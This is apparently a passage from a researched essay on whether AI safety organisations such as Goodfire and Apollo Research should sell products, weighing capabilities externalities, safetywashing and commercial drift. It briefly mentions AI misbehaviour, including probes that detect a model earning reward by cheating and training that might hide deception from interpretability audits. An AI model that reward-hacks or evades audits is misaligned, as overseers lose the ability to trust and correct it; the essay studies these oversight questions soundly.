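A later project shows how much the test's result can depend on the baseline. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit AI lab, describes how Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training had made Ai2's Olmo model more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual training examples and tested changes meant to reduce it while keeping the capability gains. A model repaired this way would be more capable than Olmo was before preference training, but safer than the version Ai2 had already trained and about equally capable. The second comparison is fairer to Goodfire because the capability gains came from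 Ai2's training. Ai2 gives no figures for either comparison.

Hendrycks defended interpretability more generally in an online exchange with Christiano after the release of ChatGPT, writing that he could not name a state-of-the-art model whose accuracy gains came from interpretability research. Christiano thought work that really shows what models are doing inside was particularly likely to have capabilities externalities. Another commenter expected such work to inspire better architectures.

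Goodfire's published results do not contradict Hendrycks's remark, because Gemma-3-12B is far from state of the art and its general scores did not rise. But the remark has become less reassuring, because leading developers disclose little about how they train their models and Goodfire now helps one of them debug training runs. If intentional design works as promised on a leading model, the remark will no longer be true.

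In the same exchange, Christiano argued that honesty research also has a large externality, because confident false statements are a major obstacle to selling AI. Hendrycks replied that making a system more valuable is not the same as making it more generally capable. That distinction helps Goodfire, because a customer's willingness to pay for fewer hallucinations does not show that the model has become better at planning or reasoning.

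### Accuracy, calibration or honesty?

A lower hallucination rate could reflect better knowledge, better calibration or greater honesty, and the experiment does not fully separate them. Corrections mostly test accuracy because they have to supply the right fact, while retractions only have to identify the doubtful claim and admit uncertainty, which is closer to calibration and honesty. Prasad and colleagues aimed for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. Of the hallucinations the monitor caught in testing, the model properly retracted 36% and corrected 22%.

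The rewards came from probes trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on whether claims were true, not whether Gemma believed them, so the training targeted accuracy. The results may still reflect something closer to honesty. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), but fewer were false, and its MMLU score provided no evidence that it knew more. One explanation is that it had learned to make claims it already had better grounds to believe.

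Gemma also seems to have information that it does not state. When the researchers drew 256 candidate corrections for each hallucination, choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade them. But this does not test honesty, which would require comparing what the model asserts with what it believes. The paper reports good calibration for the probes, not for the confidence Gemma expresses to users. A customer who wanted to know whether training had improved Gemma's calibration would need to compare its stated confidence with its accuracy before and after training, for example using RMS calibration error.

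Goodfire's publicity omits these distinctions and is also unclear about where the improvement came from. The funding announcement says that Goodfire "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". The trained model alone reduces them by 10%, and a reduction of more than half requires running a monitor while the model writes. Training probably contributed more than that 10%, since it also improved the model's corrections. The paper's abstract is more precise, stating that the 58% figure applies when the model runs together with the probes.

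This is an overstatement, but it is not clearly safetywashing. Hallucinations fell without a measured rise in general capabilities, so the safety gain is not just a relabelled capability gain. Goodfire is also open about wanting more than safety. In an earlier Goodfire essay, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Ho writes that the work is also about "unlocking the full potential of artificial intelligence". This openness weakens the charge of safetywashing, but it supports the objection that Goodfire advances capabilities.

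### The argument over customers

Goodfire's February essay drew criticism on the forum LessWrong. One critic could not see how investors would get their money back unless Goodfire helped the leading developers train their models, and expected one of those developers to eventually buy the company. The critic also doubted that Goodfire would respond well to evidence of risk, given its commercial focus and the non-disparagement agreements it had asked employees to sign. McGrath replied that the agreements were no longer part of Goodfire's default paperwork, and agreed that they were a barrier to trust.

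McGrath also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. He thought the leading developers were highly unlikely to be among its main customers, because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could build the technology themselves. But he would not promise to refuse them. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless. One example is the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which detect when a model earns its reward by cheating.

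McGrath gave another reason for keeping the option open, which was that some techniques might help alignment while producing a small, bounded gain in capabilities or a qualitative improvement. His examples included reducing hallucinations. This concession allows for the externality that the ten benchmarks did not detect, and it suggests that Goodfire accepts the weaker of Hendrycks and Mazeika's standards, which tolerates some capabilities externality.

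The critic was right to expect that a leading developer would be interested in buying Goodfire, though the company stayed independent. The work for OpenAI partly fits McGrath's exception for monitoring. Debugging training runs is harder to classify, since fixing faults in a run may make the resulting model both safer and more capable.

### Keeping an independent check

Much of the argument on LessWrong was about a different danger. Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability to audit finished models without relying on how the models behave. If developers also train models to do well on the same tools, a good result may be weaker evidence that a model is safe. This objection would apply even if Goodfire's methods added nothing to general capabilities, and neither the two-step test nor a capabilities correlation would detect the problem.

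McGrath said on LessWrong that he would endorse such training in a risky setting, such as a leading developer's main training run, only if someone found a strong solution to this concern. The essay suggests training with interpretability tools that use little compute and reserving more thorough ones for the final audit. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that the tools may share assumptions that limit their independence. In the hallucination experiment, the probes remained useful on the trained model, but Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change this.

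An interpretability researcher who had worked on similar methods defended this line of research in a separate LessWrong post, arguing that such methods might help developers specify things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reasons. The researcher also argued that interpretability has not yet been shown to work as an audit, and that leading developers were unlikely to adopt the methods soon because they would have to alter complex training systems.

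Commenters disputed the last point, and one estimated the changes would take a few days. Another said the real objection was to selling the methods to leading developers, not to studying them. A third feared developers would adopt any useful method until somebody proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. That fear seems reasonable where a company has a product to sell, but it is also a reason to do the research first, and preferably to have someone other than the seller do it.

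The researcher who wrote the post also guessed that using these methods purely to improve capabilities would damage later audits less than using them to make models safe. If so, a use of Goodfire's tools that avoids one objection may be open to the other. A customer who used them to get tidier code out of a model might create a capabilities externality without weakening later audits, while one who used them to train away deception might weaken those audits without creating the externality.

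## Deciding whether a safety organisation should sell products

Nobody has yet measured the capabilities externality of a company like Goodfire exactly. Even a founder who could measure a product's externality would still have to decide how much extra safety would justify the externality. The advice to avoid externalities altogether implies that no amount would. Paul Christiano rejected that advice in his exchange with Hendrycks, and his reasons matter even more for companies than for researchers.

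### How much an externality should count

Christiano argues that robustness research, like honesty research, makes AI products more valuable. He expects much safety work to have this effect, because machine learning researchers tend to make progress by solving problems that people already have. Researchers who avoided every externality could never work on those problems.

He would judge a project by its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. In his example, a unit is a discovery that takes a similar amount of labour in either field. A project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability has a value of 10 − *X*, so it is better than a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability whenever *X* is below 9. Avoiding all externalities means setting *X* so high that no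 realistic safety gain could make up for any acceleration.

The break-even point depends on what the founders would otherwise do, so a founder who compares the company with doing nothing will find it too easy to justify. Suppose a start-up's product would add 3 units of safety and 1 of capability, and each unit of capability cancels *X* units of safety. Compared with doing nothing, the product is worthwhile if *X* is below 3. If the founders could instead produce 2 units of safety at a charity, with no capability externality, the product is better only if *X* is below 1.

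Nobody has measured *X*, and Christiano complained that he had not seen reasonable rough estimates supporting the emphasis on externalities. He estimates that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasons that even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. If transformative AI were ten years away, a 1% speed-up would bring it about five weeks closer.

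Christiano calls this a rough argument and says one should look at the facts of each case. His figure is an average over all safety researchers, and a company that sells to the few leading developers could have a much larger effect than the average researcher. Another participant objected that safety researchers have unusually good ideas, such as training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to develop. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter less than spending money on larger models. The clearest case he could find of safety-minded people speeding up AI was OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which they intended as a capability advance.

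Hendrycks replied with his distinction between commercial value and general capability. He accepts, however, that customers are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, so even a pure safety improvement could speed up AI's arrival. He thinks this effect is very small compared with the effect of direct capabilities work. He adds that the worry proves too much, because it would also count against talking about existential risk, which draws attention and investment to AI.

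This reply is lenient towards anyone selling safety products. By Hendrycks's definition, a monitoring tool that only leads customers to deploy more AI has no capabilities externality, even though it brings more money into the industry. A commenter on BlueDot's post would count that money as a harm, since they see AI's failures, including misalignment, as an important brake on its development. The response to that comment was that developers are racing for profit and national security, and would not slow down much for lack of alignment research.

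Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about ChatGPT. OpenAI's alignment team had used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Hendrycks argued that this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and sent billions of dollars into rival efforts. Christiano instead blamed OpenAI's free public release of ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational model long before and kept it for research, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano would object to a developer deliberately creating hype, but not to safety research that makes products viable.

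Christiano's distinction is useful for a university team, which can publish a method and leave the launch to others. A start-up has to find customers and investors (Anthropic, for example, now sells Claude), so it cannot separate the method from the publicity as easily.

### The case for selling

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was changing from a charitable project legally hosted by another organisation into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its safety evaluations was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published his argument for safety products alongside the announcement.

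Hobbhahn's case for selling products depends on how much of the work transfers to the safety of future AI systems. He expects the first systems that can automate research to be scaled-up versions of current ones, so tools that customers buy today should still be useful then. Some everyday problems also resemble the dangerous ones. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also restrain a misaligned model, and a company that has built a good monitor for data leaks can adapt it to look for deception. If too little transfers, he writes, turning research into a product is more of a distraction than a help. He considers monitoring the most promising product but says its benefits have not yet been verified in practice.

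His other main argument is that investors may supply large sums faster than donors. He thinks a safety organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027, for example by having AI systems design and run evaluations. BlueDot similarly puts venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, and notes that one start-up raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year.

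BlueDot also argues that executives who would ignore a research paper know how to buy a product, and that governments can require a safeguard once companies are able to buy it. This is a good argument for selling methods like adversarial training, which few customers would choose voluntarily. BlueDot's claim that revenue is a "reality check" is weaker. Grant-funded researchers can indeed spend years on the wrong problem as long as they persuade their funders, but customers can also pay for products that don't make AI safer.

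Investors in safety companies also have a stake in this argument. Ralston's fund, SAIF, invested in Apollo. His *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI with air travel and online commerce, which grew because safety and security work made people trust them. He concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. Apollo exists to reduce that kind of danger, so the case for its product depends on the transfer that Hobbhahn describes.

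### When safety makes a model more useful

The easiest safety product to sell would be one that also improved the customer's model. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the consultancy AE Studio argues that this tax can be negative, meaning that safety work can make a model more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which leading developers adopted because it made models better at conversation and other tasks, but which also made their outputs less dangerous. AE Studio quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that such training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

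"Negative alignment tax" is a more flattering name for a capabilities externality. AE Studio considers it an advantage because it expects developers to build powerful AI anyway, and to adopt a safety method without outside pressure if it helps them compete. In Christiano's terms, such a method is worthwhile only if the benefit of wider adoption exceeds *X* times the acceleration.

Commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputed its example of human feedback, which trains a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. Following instructions makes the model more useful and arguably more dangerous, while refusing makes it safer and slightly less useful. A developer that cared only about usefulness could leave out the refusals, so safety may still reduce usefulness even if the two kinds of training together increase it. Another commenter noted that safety research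 could make AI more useful on average but still leave safe AI harder to build than dangerous AI.

AE Studio also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. This shows little more than that most respondents reject the strictest possible rule, because even a cautious researcher might accept a one-in-a-million chance.

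Experiments on the size of the tax have had mixed results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training a reasoning model on safety data reduced its general abilities, with larger safety gains bringing larger losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a different method, adding synthetic data to a model's training mix, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. For a cautious seller, a tax close to zero may be better than a negative one, because customers have little reason to refuse the product and it does not speed up AI.

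### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn's essay is also one of the better sources of arguments against selling. He warns that a company can begin with good intentions and get "pulled sideways" by what customers want. It might start by selling safety evaluations to leading developers, who then ask for capability evaluations and reinforcement learning (RL) environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring in which a model learns by trial and error), both of which are more profitable. Or it might build safety monitors and discover that customers will pay more to use them for analysing capabilities. It might also find leading developers too small a market and move to ordinary business customers, whose problems have no clear connection to advanced AI.

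Hobbhahn admits to worrying about his own motivated reasoning. A founder can defend almost any such move by saying that revenue from RL environments will fund more safety research, or that monitoring ordinary faults will teach the company to monitor dangerous ones. Hobbhahn thinks both claims can be true, which makes them hard to check. One commenter on his post recommended the first strategy, advising founders to build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more capital and a larger team.

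Hobbhahn sets five conditions for a worthwhile product:

- It speeds up safety directly, and more than it speeds up capabilities.
- There is a clear hypothesis about why it would help with far more capable systems.
- It leads to safer deployment of advanced AI agents.
- Improving it for customers also improves safety at the frontier.
- It is profitable.

The fourth condition is the hardest to keep meeting because it applies to every later decision about the product. Theoretical research and most governance work would not be profitable, and Hobbhahn would leave them to non-profits and governments.

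A commenter who was considering building monitors suggested also asking whether the capabilities team of a company indifferent to safety would build the same thing. If so, a "safety monitor" may just be a tool that makes AI reliable enough to sell. Apollo replied that monitors will probably make some commercial applications more effective, but are unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full time. The commenter answered that more useful applications would still make it more profitable to develop the underlying models. Christiano and Hendrycks had the same disagreement about commercial value.

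Charities also have to please their funders. A careers adviser who often hears from would-be founders still recommends trying a non-profit first, because funders usually want to improve the world, while customers mostly want a product that makes their own lives better. Customers may also pay for the appearance of safety. A developer can cite an outside evaluation in its publicity, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for income has a reason not to object. The evaluator is then partly selling public relations, which is one of the sources of safetywashing. AE Studio expects this problem to grow. In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, it argues that people who care about safety should respond by competing in the market, and that any capability gains from their companies would be negligible compared with the industry's current pace.

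Apollo has tried to protect its purpose by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became the first mission director. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors can outvote him unless his position carries a veto. Apollo has not abandoned evaluations so far. In November 2026, it published an account of a four-month pilot with OpenAI, in which six evaluators examined training, testing and internal deployment.

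Legal structure offers only limited protection. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. It also argues that employees and business partners who own a share of future profits can push the company to pursue profit. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then took him back within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an important investor and supplier. BlueDot lists being able to offer employees shares as an advantage of companies, but those shares also give employees a reason to resist a costly safety decision.

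Financial interests can also affect advice to governments. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the papers behind both objections, held a stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company, while helping to draft a California AI safety bill. Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that critics alleged a conflict of interest because the bill would have required some companies to use auditing tools. Gray Swan (2024) replied that it would not design products to meet the bill's requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The episode shows that someone can worry about capabilities externalities and still consider a safety company worth backing, though it is not evidence against his tests.

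### The record of earlier companies

In 2025, former employees of Epoch AI launched Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. The news prompted a forum discussion titled *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*. The poster, who was developing tools to automate safety research, said they had received opposite verdicts on the same idea from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month apart.

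One commenter wrote that, as far as they could tell, every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had been net negative. They soon called this too general and limited it to generalist frontier AI companies. They thought narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up artificial general intelligence (AGI) were probably net positive. The revised claim does not cover most sellers of monitoring or red-teaming, and another participant praised Gray Swan and Haize Labs for making models harder to jailbreak.

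Another commenter thought almost all start-ups were good for the world but saw a particular danger for safety-minded founders. People who expect powerful AI sooner than most have an advantage in betting on it, and their most profitable bet may be to build AGI or speed up AI research. This helps explain how a company can drift towards such work even if everyone there still believes in the risks.

Sorting companies by field is too simple, because a leading developer could use the same interpretability tool to audit a model or to train a more capable one. A third commenter sorted them this way, counting interpretability, alignment, evaluation and security firms as positive.

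Anthropic is the most disputed example. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by its chief executive, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes safety something that developers compete on. Amodei also wrote in the essay that developers must improve AI capabilities more slowly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in a second essay on 30 November.

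Between the two essays, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

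Critics see Anthropic as a company founded for safety that is speeding up the race it warns about. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for AI developers to pause their research as soon as possible and criticises Amodei for rejecting a pause. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it let METR examine non-public data, and that a charity calling for a slowdown would have had no training run to delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly supports both sides. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

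Anthropic improves its models on purpose, so its acceleration is not a capabilities externality in the usual sense and is poor evidence about a small firm that sells monitoring. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. If that information could have helped them, an evaluation company can create a capabilities externality even by publishing a safety evaluation, and redacting evidence to prevent this makes the evaluation harder for outsiders to check.

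### Questions for founders and funders

The order of these questions matters, because a bad answer to the first makes the rest unnecessary.

1. Does the product improve safety by more than a better model would? If the before-and-after comparison shows no gain at equal capability, or the only evidence is a score that rises with capability, there is no safety case for selling it.

2. Who will use it, and for what? It should count heavily against a product if its main use is to help leading developers train more capable models. Selling those developers an auditing tool is much easier to defend.

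3. How low must *X* be for the product to beat the best alternative use of the same people and money? The lower the figure, the weaker the case. A founder who has compared the company only with doing nothing has not answered the question.

4. Would a company indifferent to safety build it anyway? If so, selling it probably does little extra harm, but it also does little extra good. An investor might still want to fund it, while a donor should look elsewhere.

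5. Why would it still help with much more capable systems? "We will learn from our customers" is not enough. The founder should be able to name the method or the problem that carries over, and say what evidence would show that it does not.

6. What will the company refuse to sell, and who can enforce the refusal? A founder who cannot name a profitable product that the company would turn down has no protection against getting pulled sideways. Public benefit status alone is a poor answer, as is a mission director whom colleagues can simply outvote.

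7. What will a customer believe after reading the sales material? False confidence counts against a product, but a company can correct its claims more easily than its business model. This should be decisive only if the company refuses to correct them or could not sell the product without them.
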